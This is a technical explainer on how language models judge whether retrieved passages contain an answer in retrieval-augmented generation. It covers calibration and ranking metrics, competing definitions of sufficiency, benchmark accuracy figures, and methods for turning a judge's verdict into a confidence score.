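# Language models judging whether retrieved text contains an answer: how reliable their confidence is, and how prompting and temperature change it

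## Asking a model whether retrieved text contains an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions from documents instead of from memory alone. A search step picks a few passages from a document collection or the web, and the model receives them with the question and writes an answer. Sometimes the passages are on the right topic but don't contain the answer, and the model can still write a response as fluent as one the passages support.

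For that reason, many systems add a check. They show a language model the question and the passages, ask whether the passages contain an answer, and turn the reply into a score that determines the next step. The passages are usually called retrieved text, or context. A question is answerable from the retrieved text if the text contains enough to answer it, and a model that judges this is an answerability judge. The judge may be the same model that writes the answer or a separate one.

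### The procedure on one question

Suppose someone asks which opened first, the Golden Gate Bridge or the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and the search step returns this:

> The Golden Gate Bridge opened in May 1937. Visitors often compare it with the Sydney Harbour Bridge, whose steel arch spans 503 metres.

The system sends the question and the passage to the judge and instructs it to output yes or no, along with the probability that the passage contains enough information to answer. A good judge outputs no and a low probability, say 0.1. The system can then answer anyway, search again, or abstain (decline to answer). Another search makes sense here because the missing fact, the Sydney bridge's opening date, is easy to name. A query for that date returns a passage with "March 1932", the judge outputs yes with a probability of 0.95, and the model answers that the Sydney bridge opened first.

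The opening passage is easy to misjudge because it is so clearly relevant. *SURE-RAG* (2026) starts from the observation that a passage can mention the right entities and still fail to justify an answer. Whether the evidence is sufficient also depends on the whole set of passages. Neither bridge passage answers the question alone, so a judge that read them one at a time would reject both. Zhang (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, works with comparison questions of this kind, where a judge that assesses the text as a whole can overlook the one missing date.

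An early version of the procedure, *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), scored documents for relevance. If the score was high, the system kept and refined the documents. If it was low, the system discarded them and searched the web instead. For scores in between, it refined the documents and also searched the web. *CANOPY* (2026), a system for multimodal retrieval, has a language model read all the evidence gathered so far. If the model judges it insufficient, it names a missing fact and writes the next query. The loop ends when the model judges the evidence sufficient or the rounds run out, and in the last round the system answers without this check. The *CANOPY* paper treats a judgment of sufficiency as a stopping rule that does not guarantee the evidence is complete.

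Zhang points out that a system that answers too soon will sound sure of things its passages never established. One that keeps searching after it has enough evidence wastes queries and time, and one that declines to answer without naming the missing fact leaves the user without a next step. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) adds that because the system stops at the first score above its threshold, one mistaken yes in an early round prevents every later round, even if the judge would have done well in them. An extra search can also turn a correct draft answer into a wrong one by adding text.

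### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People often confuse three questions: whether the text contains an answer, whether the judge's verdict is right, and whether the final answer is right. These can have different answers. For example, a judge can correctly say that the text contains an answer, and the final answer can still be wrong.

Whether the text contains an answer depends only on the question and the text. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the label so that it can be applied without knowing the true answer, which makes it usable in a running system. The next section gives the exact definition. Under this definition, a text can contain a false answer. If the Sydney passage had misprinted 1932 as 1942, the two passages together would still contain an answer, and a judge that replied yes would be right, but the final answer, the Golden Gate, would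 be wrong.

The opposite case, in which the text lacks an answer and a verdict of no is right but the final answer is right too, is at least as important. Given only the opening passage, the model might still answer "Sydney" because it learned the date in training. Most papers use the term parametric knowledge for the model's own knowledge, which it learned in training and can recall without the text. A blind guess between the two bridges would also be right half the time.

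von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, give each of these things its own yes/no variable: whether the text holds all the information the question requires, what the judge replied, whether the system abstained, and whether the final answer is correct. They then define a further variable, generator success, for the behaviour they want. The system succeeds if it abstains when the text is insufficient, or answers correctly when the text is sufficient. By that standard, "Sydney" from memory is a correct answer and a failure.

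Joren and colleagues are more lenient. Their ideal system answers correctly whenever the text and the model's own knowledge together are enough, and otherwise abstains or asks for more information. The better standard seems to depend on what the user needs. Someone who has to trace every claim to a document will want the strict one, while someone with a casual question probably won't care. Luo uses a different target, whether the answering model can already produce the official answer from the text gathered so far, and notes that meeting it does not show the evidence is complete.

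### Calibration and ranking

We can treat the judge's score as the probability that the text contains an answer. The score may be a probability the model states when asked, the probability it assigns to the word "yes", or the share of repeated runs in which it answers "yes" when the sampling temperature is set to allow some randomness. Any of these scores can be good or bad in two separate ways.

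Scores are calibrated when they match how often the cases turn out to be positive. Put simply, for a yes/no classifier, about 80% of cases scored 0.8 should be positive (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026, *CalArena*). Ranking, or discrimination, is whether texts that contain an answer get higher scores than texts that lack one.

In an invented example, a judge scores 100 question-passage pairs, giving 60 of them 0.9 and the other 40 0.2. The passage contains the answer in 45 of the 60 pairs scored 0.9, a frequency of 0.75, and in 12 of the 40 scored 0.2, a frequency of 0.30.

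Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by grouping pairs with similar scores, finding the gap in each group between the average score and the share of pairs whose text contains an answer, and averaging those gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score, which doesn't require grouping, is the mean squared difference between each pair's score and its outcome, which is 1 if the text contains an answer and 0 if it doesn't. Lower values are better for both measures.

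```
ECE   = 0.60 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.40 × |0.20 − 0.30|
      = 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13

Brier = (45 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² + 12 × 0.8² + 28 × 0.2²) / 100
      = 0.214
```

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen text with an answer scores above a randomly chosen text without one, with ties counting half. The 57 texts with an answer and 43 without make 2,451 pairs. The text with an answer scores higher in 45 × 28 = 1,260 of them. Another 1,011 are ties, because both texts got 0.9 or both got 0.2. The AUROC is therefore (1,260 + 505.5) / 2,451, or about 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

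Suppose the system's owner corrects the mismatch by changing every 0.9 to 0.75 and every 0.2 to 0.30. ECE drops to zero, but AUROC stays the same. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) states the general rule that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order does not affect it.

| Scores given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
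| 0.9 and 0.2, as the judge gave them | 0.13 | 0.214 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 and 0.30, after relabelling | 0 | 0.197 | 0.72 |
| 0.57 for every pair | 0 | 0.245 | 0.50 |

The last row shows that a judge can have a perfect ECE without being useful. A judge that ignores the text and always gives the overall rate of 0.57 is perfectly calibrated on these pairs, but it can't help decide which texts contain an answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point about predicting a dataset's overall accuracy.

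An owner can correct a judge's calibration afterwards, using labelled pairs for which someone has checked whether the text really contains an answer. The correction should be tested on pairs that weren't used to fit it. (The zero in the table is zero by construction, and fresh pairs would give a slightly higher value.) Recalibration usually can't improve ranking. The 0.9 label covers 45 texts with an answer and 15 without, and the score alone can't separate them. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes this as information lost in compressing the input to a score, which no later recalibration can restore. If a judge ranked backwards, flipping its scores would fix the ranking. Otherwise, better ranking requires a better judge or an additional signal.

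*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits scores such as the Brier score into calibration error, which the best possible remapping of the confidence values would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. For this judge, calibration error is 0.0175 and refinement error is 0.1965. Most of its Brier score therefore comes from pairs it cannot separate, and another judge could have a lower Brier score without being better calibrated.

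Even a correctable error in the judge's confidence leads to bad decisions if nobody corrects it. Suppose that answering from a text with no answer in it is four times as bad as one needless search. The system should then answer only when the probability that the text contains an answer is above 0.8. The judge's score of 0.9 is above that threshold, but the true frequency is only 0.75, so a system that used the uncorrected score would answer 60 questions for which it should have searched again.

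### Why ECE depends on the groups

The judge in the example used only two scores, so the groups were obvious. Putting all 100 pairs into one group instead gives an average score of 0.62 and a true frequency of 0.57. ECE then falls from 0.13 to 0.05, even though the judge hasn't changed, because scores that were too high cancel out scores that were too low.

Very small groups cause the opposite problem, making a well-calibrated judge look miscalibrated. Suppose the relabelled judge gave every pair a slightly different score (0.7501, 0.7502 and so on), and each pair got its own group. Each group's "frequency" would then be 0 or 1, and ECE would be about 0.39 even though the judge is well calibrated. Kipnis (2026) analyses this trade-off for forecasts of continuous quantities in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* and derives the largest number of groups that a sample can support.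 In his setting, that number grows with the square of the sample size.

*Rescaling confidence* (2026) describes how language models' stated scores tend to bunch on a few round values near the top of the scale. Changing the group width can therefore move a large share of the data at once. For example, 0.90 and 0.95 fall in the same group when groups are 0.1 wide, but separate when they are 0.05 wide. Some researchers use smoothing to avoid choosing a width. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of ECE without groups.

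### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing for weather forecasters, who could improve their marks under some scoring systems by forecasting something other than what they expected. His score removes the temptation. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected penalty is

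```
p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²
```

The forecaster has no control over p(1 − p), and the other term is zero only when q equals p. If p is 0.75, the average penalty is 0.1875 for reporting 0.75, 0.21 for reporting 0.9, and 0.25 for reporting 1. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the distance between report and outcome. It would then average 0.375 for reporting 0.75 and only 0.25 for reporting 1, so the forecaster would score better by exaggerating.

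Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. This is useful for language models whether or not they have beliefs, because over many pairs the score still favours probabilities that match the observed frequencies. Brier's original figures are twice the modern ones because he summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain.

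### Calibrated for what

These measures can give different results depending on the outcome the scores are compared with. So far the outcome has been whether the text contains an answer, but it can also be whether the judge's verdict is right. The score is then the judge's confidence in its verdict, so a 0.2 probability that the text contains an answer becomes a verdict of no with confidence 0.8. In the example, 45 of the 60 yes verdicts and 28 of the 40 no verdicts are right. ECE is still 0.13 and the Brier score is still 0.214, but AUROC, now the chance that a right verdict carries more confidence than a wrong one, falls from 0.72 to 0.53. The judge's confidence therefore barely separates right verdicts from wrong ones, even though its scores are fairly good at separating texts that contain an answer from those that don't.

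The accuracy of the final answer can differ even more from the share of texts that contain the answer. Suppose that, of the 60 pairs at 0.9, the system answers 42 correctly from texts that contain the answer and another 12 from its own knowledge where the text lacks it. It then gets 54 of 60 right, so 0.9 is perfectly calibrated as a forecast that the final answer will be right. It is still 15 points too high as a forecast that the text contains the answer, because only 45 of the 60 texts do.

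## How a model judges whether the text contains the answer

All of these calculations assume that someone has already decided which texts contain an answer, and people use at least four definitions to decide this. A text may count if the words of the answer appear in it, if it states the answer outright, if it entails an answer that is already known, or if any answer follows from it. A judge that does well under one definition can do badly under another.

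### Four definitions on the same cases

String matching and outright statement need little explanation. The other two look alike but take different inputs:

```
Entailment:   given Q, C and A, does C support "the answer to Q is A"?
Sufficiency:  given Q and C, is there any A′ for which
              C supports "the answer to Q is A′"?
```

Q is the question, C is the retrieved text, and A is a reference answer already accepted as correct. Joren and colleagues introduced the sufficiency test, and Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025) write it in nearly this form in *Generate but Verify*. Joren and colleagues require only that A′ be plausible, meaning the right kind of thing. If the question asks for a birthplace, A′ has to be a place, but not necessarily the correct one.

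A text that entails the reference answer is also sufficient. But a sufficient text may not entail the reference answer, because it may support a different one. The table applies all four definitions to the bridge question and to examples adapted from Joren and colleagues.

| Question and text | Reference answer | String appears | Stated outright | Entails reference | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
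| Which bridge opened first? Text dates only the Golden Gate (1937) but mentions the Sydney Harbour Bridge | Sydney Harbour Bridge | yes | no | no | no |
| Same, plus Sydney's date, 1932 | Sydney Harbour Bridge | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Same, with 1932 misprinted as 1942 | Sydney Harbour Bridge | yes | no | no | yes |
| What is Bob's birthplace? His mother's birthplace is New York | New York | yes | no | no | no |
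| Same, plus: his mother is Alice, and all of Alice's children have New York as their birthplace | New York | yes | no | yes | yes |
| What country does Ali live in? Ali lives in Paris | France | no | no | no | no |
| Same, plus: Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend | France | no | no | probably | yes |
| What sport does Mia play? Mia from New York plays basketball, Mia from California plays volleyball | basketball | yes | yes, of one Mia | unclear | yes |

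String matching produces both false positives and false negatives. It accepts the first bridge text because the passage happens to name the right bridge, and it rejects the second Ali text because the word "France" is missing. Requiring the text to state the answer outright excludes almost any passage that takes a step of reasoning, including the two bridge passages that most readers would call sufficient.

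### Inference and ambiguity

Joren and colleagues expect a judge to combine facts over as many as four steps, but not to add a connection that the text lacks. For example, a text that says where Bob's mother was born doesn't establish where Bob was born unless it also says where all her children were born.

Their treatment of ambiguity is harder to follow. The Mia text is sufficient because it distinguishes the two Mias and gives a sport for each. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because Paris could be in France or in Texas. Yet "France" is surely a plausible answer to the question about Ali, so the text would count as sufficient under a literal reading of the definition. Their informal description is stricter because it requires a definitive answer and excludes texts that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. One way to reconcile these is to imagine that the questioner has said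 exactly whom they mean, and to call a text sufficient if it then leaves only one answer. The Mia text passes this test, but the Ali text fails because it still leaves two answers.

This rule is reasonable for labelling data, but it can lead to wrong answers in a live system. If a user asks what sport Mia plays and means the Californian, the judge outputs "yes" and the answering model may then wrongly answer "basketball". The system should instead give both answers or ask which Mia the user means.

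Even with the rule settled, people disagree about how much inference to allow. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, give the example of a news report that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to their tour. The question is how much the band earned from the tour. A model judged the text insufficient on one run, because total earnings may include other income, and sufficient on another. The benchmark labels the text "sufficient", although the "insufficient" judgment seems to reflect a more careful reading.

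In another of their examples, the question is who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria. The text names the companies that run the trains, but the benchmark's makers had removed a mention that the government owns the lines. A lenient judge called the text sufficient, based on the plausible but false inference that the operators own the lines.

Jain and Garimella's method has adjustable strictness. One model proposes what information is missing, and a second checks whether the text really lacks it. On FaithEval, a benchmark of texts with the key information removed, the method scored 57.6% when the checker accepted reasonable inferences and 90.2% when it required explicit matches. The part of FaithEval they used contains only unanswerable questions, so a judge that called every question unanswerable would score 100%. The increase is therefore good evidence that the judgment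 depends on how strictly "contains the answer" is defined, but it only weakly supports the strict version as the better judge.

Some researchers use graded scales instead of a yes/no judgment. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a benchmark with five levels of sufficiency, including one for partial support from which a reader can still infer an answer. *Augmenting Researchy Questions with Sub-question Judgments* (2025) uses a prompt for rating text from 0 to 5, where 5 means highly relevant, complete and accurate. This scale combines three properties in one score, and a judge with no other source can do little to check accuracy.

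### Sufficient for whom, and sufficient but false

The misprinted bridge date showed that a sufficient text can lead to a false answer. A claim can also be true or false even when the available evidence doesn't settle it, as *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), a paper on fact-checking, points out.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, argue that whether a text is sufficient depends on the model reading it. They sample ten answers from a model given the text and use them to estimate how often it answers correctly. By this measure, the first bridge passage is sufficient for a model that remembers when the Sydney bridge opened, because that model will nearly always answer correctly, but not for a model that doesn't know the date. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, argue instead that sufficiency is a property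 of the question and the passages, and that a score trained on correct answers will reward a model for what it remembers.

The better choice depends on the use. Li and colleagues' success rate suits a system that only has to get the answer right, but not one whose readers must be able to find the answer in the cited passages. Calculating the success rate also requires a reference answer for grading the samples. A live system doesn't have one, so it has to predict the rate.

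### SQuAD 2.0 and the problem of easy negatives

The standard test of this ability comes from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset that Pranav Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang published in 2018. In its predecessor, every question had an answer in the accompanying passage, so a system could do well by always picking the most likely phrase. For the new version, annotators wrote questions about the passage that it didn't answer. According to *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025), some systems adapted by adding a "no answer" option to the model that picks the phrase, while others had a second model check the candidate answer against the text. One system of the second type reached an F1 score of about 74.2, the best at the time.

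Chen and colleagues scored SQuAD 2.0 questions by counting how many of their words appear in the passage. This score ranked answerable questions above unrelated ones in 99.3% of comparisons, but above questions that annotators had written to be unanswerable in only 57.3%, not far above chance. A judge tested on unrelated questions could therefore score very well by recognizing only the topic.

Other datasets contain subtler unintended clues to whether the text is sufficient. Suppose the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born, and the text has one passage naming Bong Joon-ho and another giving his year of birth. Deleting the second passage makes the text insufficient, but also shorter. In IIRC, a dataset about incomplete information, the sufficient text can be identified 89.1% of the time from the number of passages alone. Replacing the second passage with one about the film's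 awards keeps the length the same, but the new passage may share fewer words with the question.

### The 115-pair test

The most-cited accuracy figure for an answerability judge comes from a set of only 115 questions and their texts, which Joren and colleagues took from four question-answering benchmarks. They labelled each pair by hand, without using reference answers or model responses. They deliberately made the set hard, with insufficient texts that often contain closely related information, such as the name of the person the question asks about.

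The main judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from May 2024. Following its prompt, the model first lists the smaller questions that need settling, including any assumptions hidden in the original question and any arithmetic. It answers them in turn, writes an explanation, and outputs 1 if the text contains the answer or 0 if it doesn't. One version of the prompt includes a worked example, which asks when the publisher of a Roald Dahl booklet ceased to exist. The text names the British Railways Board as the publisher and separately gives 1963 to 2001 as the Board's years of operation, so the label is 1. The prompt leaves out the special rules for ambiguous questions and texts, so the judge has to work out those rules itself.

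Joren and colleagues compared it with three other methods. FLAMe is a 24-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to rate text. TRUE-NLI is an 11-billion-parameter entailment model that checks whether the text supports the reference answer, and string matching looks for that answer's words. The published percentages imply 62 sufficient and 53 insufficient pairs, which gives the error counts here. (A breakdown in the paper's appendix implies 63 and 52.)

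| Judge | Needs a reference answer | Accuracy | Sufficient texts missed, of 62 | False "yes", of 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | no | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | no | 87.0% | 8 | 7 |
| FLAMe | no | 87.8% | 4 | 10 |
| TRUE-NLI | yes | 82.6% | 17 | 3 |
| String matching | yes | 80.9% | 15 | 7 |

As the definitions predict, TRUE-NLI seldom accepts an insufficient text but misses texts that support an answer other than the reference. Its score is somewhat inflated because Joren and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave it the best F1 score on these same 115 pairs. FLAMe makes the most false yes errors, perhaps partly because its context window is short. It read long texts in chunks, and a yes on any chunk counted as a yes for the whole text, so it had several chances to make the same mistake.

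With only 115 pairs, the 95% interval for Gemini's accuracy is roughly 87% to 96% with the example and 80% to 92% without it. Gemini judged seven more pairs correctly with the example, so the gain is suggestive at best. FLAMe's score differs by one pair from Gemini's score without the example.

### What newer measurements add

Jain and Garimella ran the one-example prompt on GPT-4o, another 2024 model, across eleven datasets, after removing questions that GPT-4o could answer without the text. Accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. It was highest on datasets whose questions mainly require finding specific facts, such as 2WikiMultiHopQA (88%) and HotpotQA (84%). It was close to 60% on questions about Reddit posts, which often require inference, and on the version of MuSiQue that includes unanswerable questions. MuSiQue questions take two to four steps, and each unanswerable version leaves out the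 fact needed for one step.

In the largest recent test, Chen and colleagues ran Joren and colleagues' prompt on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, using 74,841 question-text records from six datasets. They matched each sufficient record with insufficient ones built from the same example and counted how often the judge scored the sufficient one higher, with ties counting half. For a judge that outputs only yes or no, this is roughly the average of how often it outputs yes for sufficient texts and how often it outputs no for insufficient ones. Luna scored 0.784 overall, ranging from 0.676 on invented news stories to 0.864 on questions about new Wikipedia articles. Gemini's score on the 115 pairs, computed the same way, is 0.930.

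Chen and colleagues' pairs are near misses by design, so this doesn't mean that judges have got worse. The GPT-4o and Luna results can be roughly compared on the three datasets they share. On MuSiQue with its own unanswerable versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, and Luna scored 0.788. But GPT-4o was slightly ahead on SQuAD 2.0 (83% against 0.799) and further ahead on HotpotQA (84% against 0.764). These results are mixed and the researchers prepared the data differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether judges have improved overall. Some of the remaining errors will be errors in the labels, which Lavi, Milo and Geva have found in benchmarks of this kind.

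The 0.784 is far from the often-quoted 93%. When Chen and colleagues kept only MuSiQue pairs in which the answer's words appear on both sides, Luna's score fell to 0.730. On 3,149 pairs of texts from two real search methods, where only one method had found all the needed passages, Luna scored 0.800.

Chen and colleagues' RINSE, a much smaller scorer than Luna, did better on the main test, with a score of 0.837. It checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether the internal activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter model resemble those it has when texts are sufficient. The comparison slightly disadvantages Luna because its yes/no labels tied on 26% to 57% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, while RINSE gives a fine-grained score. On SQuAD 2.0, RINSE did clearly worse than Luna, scoring 0.684 against 0.799.

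Partial chains of evidence seem especially hard to judge. Li and colleagues gave models MuSiQue questions that need three passages, each depending on the one before, and asked whether the information was enough to answer correctly. With only the first two passages, the average probability of "enough" was 0.71, but the models' success rate was 0.06. Their confidence rose with every relevant passage, even though the answer depended on the last one. After training on success rates, the 0.71 estimate fell to 0.16.

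The accuracy of smaller judges built for deployment can depend heavily on the texts they are given. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM add-on that trains an 8-billion-parameter Granite model to label a question answerable or unanswerable. On SQuAD 2.0, it caught 68% of the unanswerable questions and accepted 87% of the answerable ones. On MT-RAG, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, it caught 89% and accepted 82%. But on a subset of MT-RAG where each question came with just five retrieved passages, it caught only 37% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 8% for the ordinary Granite model.

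### Why a "yes" is worth less when answers are rare

Even if the 93% figure held everywhere, yes verdicts would be less reliable where fewer of the texts were sufficient. With one example, Gemini gave a yes to 58 of the 62 sufficient texts (93.5%) and to 4 of the 53 insufficient ones (7.5%), so 94% of its yes verdicts were right. But just over half the texts in that set were sufficient, and a search step may return a much smaller share.

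Suppose that only 20% of texts contain the answer and the judge's two rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 texts:

```
200 contain the answer:   200 × 0.935 = 187 correct "yes"
800 do not:               800 × 0.075 =  60 false "yes"

Share of "yes" verdicts that are right = 187 / (187 + 60) = 76%
```

The judge hasn't changed, but almost a quarter of its yes verdicts are now wrong. With the penalties in the earlier example, the system should answer only when the probability that the text contains the answer is above 80%. A yes verdict is therefore enough when it is right 94% of the time, but not when it is right only 76% of the time.

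| Share of texts that contain an answer | "Yes" verdicts that are right | "No" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 98% | 76% |
| 54% (the 115 pairs) | 94% | 92% |
| 20% | 76% | 98% |

The share of answerable questions varies between real collections. In Filice and colleagues' benchmarks, it was 82% for Natural Questions (real queries matched with Wikipedia passages), 81% for NoMIRACL, and 50% for the biomedical set BioASQ. It could plausibly be as low as 20% when a judge reads passages one at a time, or in later search rounds that no longer include the easy questions.

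The 76% is uncertain because it is based on four errors. The 95% interval for a rate of 4 in 53 runs from about 3% to 18%, so the share of yes verdicts that are correct could be anywhere from 57% to 89%. The 76% also depends on the insufficient texts being as hard as those in the 115 pairs. The judge will do better if most of them are off topic, and worse if the search step is good at finding near misses. If the judge were right on 78.4% of both sufficient and insufficient texts, which would match Luna's average on Chen and colleagues' pairs, only 48% of its yes verdicts would be correct.

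### Why some judges ask for a reference answer

Some deployed judges require the correct answer in advance, so they don't have to search for a possible answer A′. Microsoft's *RetrievalSufficiency judge* takes the retrieved documents and either a list of expected facts or an expected response. It returns yes if the documents contain everything needed to produce those facts. Otherwise, it returns no and explains what is missing.

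One of Microsoft's examples shows how a reference helps. The question asks for all the components of MLflow, a software tool, and the retrieved document mentions "multiple components including Tracking and Projects". Without a reference, a judge might accept those two as the answer. The expected facts also list Models and Registry, so the omission is obvious. A reference would also expose the misprinted bridge date, because the text would not support the expected answer. The drawback is that the judge can reject a text that supports a different but acceptable answer, as happened with TRUE-NLI on the 115 pairs.

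A judge that needs a reference answer is useful for testing a search step on questions that someone has already answered. It can't help with a live question, because a system that had the reference answer could send it straight to the user.

A live system can use its own draft answer instead. Filice and colleagues compared two methods. In the first, the model judges whether the passages contain an answer before generating one. In the second, it generates an answer and then checks whether the passages support it. Checking afterwards gave a higher average F1 score for all six models, with both ways of generating the answer, though often by only a point or two. The score is based on finding answers that the passages support, so it doesn't directly measure whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. If the draft is wrong, the check can correctly reject it even though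 the passages contain a good answer that the model missed.

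## Turning the judgment into a confidence score

When a model judges that a passage contains the answer, its "yes" doesn't show whether the case was close or obvious. A system that trades off wrong answers against extra searches therefore needs a confidence score as well as a verdict. There are four common ways to get this score, and they can give different scores for the same question and passage.

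### Four numbers from one verdict

Take the opening bridge passage again, the one that dates only the Golden Gate. The judge reasons briefly and then writes "no". With invented values, the four methods might give these probabilities that the passage contains an answer:

```
Stated confidence:    the judge writes "no, probability 0.10"     0.10
Token confidence:     e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^4.5) = 1.65 / 91.67      0.02
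Vote share:           2 runs out of 10 end in "yes"               0.20
Hidden-state probe:   1 / (1 + e^1.1)                             0.25
```

Stated confidence is the number the judge writes when the prompt asks for one. It requires only text output, so it works with any commercial model, and it adds only a few words to the response. The prompt has to make clear whether the number is the judge's confidence in its verdict or the probability that the passage contains an answer. A program that treats "no, confidence 90" as a 0.90 probability that the passage contains an answer is probably reversing the judge's meaning.

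Token confidence is calculated from the scores a language model computes before it writes anything. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a raw score for every token it could write. In the example, "yes" has a score of 0.5 and "no" has 4.5. Raising e to each score and dividing by the total gives "yes" a probability of 0.02. A real program also has to add the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "YES". This method takes a single run, but many commercial services don't return token probabilities.

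Token confidence is often saturated, meaning very close to 0 or 1, even when the verdict is wrong. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematics questions, attributes this to training, which teaches models to predict the next token, not to estimate whether a finished response is correct. Reasoning before the verdict can also inflate token confidence. If the reasoning ends with "so the passage gives no opening date for Sydney", "no" is almost certain to follow, even if the earlier steps were weak.

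Vote share avoids that by repeating the whole process, including the reasoning, and counting the verdicts. If the judge gave its verdict immediately, without reasoning, repeated runs at a sampling temperature of 1 would only give a noisy estimate of the token probability. When the judge reasons first, its reasoning can differ between runs. Ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one and still give a coarse score. If the true share is 0.2, about 97% of batches will contain between zero and four yes votes. More runs reduce the noise, but if the judge misreads the passage the same way every time, its wrong verdict will still get a vote share of 1.

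A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. In the example, the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and sums the results to get −1.1, which a standard formula converts to 0.25. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes of this general kind on 4,000 examples with known correct verdicts. Each probe reads the activations at the last token from a layer near the middle of the model, and training minimizes the Brier score. A probe adds almost no computation to a run, but it needs access to the model's internals and may need replacing if the judge is trained further.

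The meaning of the probe's score depends on its training labels. Radharapu and colleagues trained their probe on labels for whether the verdict was right, so it estimates confidence in the verdict. A probe trained on labels for whether the text contains an answer would estimate answerability instead.

| Score | Access | Labelled examples | Cost per judgment | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
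| Stated confidence | text output | none | one run | too high |
| Token confidence | token probabilities | none | one run | near 0 or 1 even when wrong |
| Vote share | text output | none | often ten runs | a repeated mistake looks certain |
| Hidden-state probe | activations | thousands | one run | poor calibration on unfamiliar data |

"None" in the labels column means the method produces a score without labelled pairs, but checking or correcting that score still requires them. A good result for one score doesn't imply a good result for the others. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse.

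### P(True) and P(IK)

Two of these scores, both still used in later papers, come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study of confidence in language models. The study used Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. The model first answers the question. A second prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer, with the options (A) True and (B) False, and P(True) is the token probability of (A). The later paper *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) estimates P(True) both from the token probability of "True" and from the share of repeated runs that return "True".

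Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration much more than its ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was true also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and checked them. A question with 20 correct answers appeared in the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then trained the model with an extra output that predicts this label. This method resembles a probe, except that the training changed the whole model rather than only the small classifier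 on top.

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. On LAMBADA, a test of completing passages of text, the same trivia-trained version had an AUROC of only 0.606. P(IK) probably measured, in part, how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using questions that only one of them got right. Each model's P(IK) averaged about 0.47 on the questions that only it got right and 0.41 on those that only the other got right.

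When source text is added to the question, predicting P(IK) becomes similar to judging whether the text contains an answer. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was added, although the model had learned to predict P(IK) only from questions without articles. Across the trivia set, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

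This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that P(IK) can detect a missing answer, because the articles were relevant ones supplied with the questions. A proper test would also need articles on the right topic with the answer removed, like the near misses in Chen and colleagues' pairs. The paper's closest experiment used hints for mathematics problems. Hints taken from a different problem lowered P(IK), as they should. Hints that led to a wrong answer gave lower scores than good hints, but still partly misled the model.

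Even with passages in the prompt, P(IK) estimates the success rate that Li and colleagues use to define sufficiency. It can be high just because the model already knows the answer, so it doesn't estimate answerability.

### What stated confidence is computed from

A model that writes "90" as its confidence score might work out the number when prompted, or it might report an assessment it has already made. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions without supplied text.

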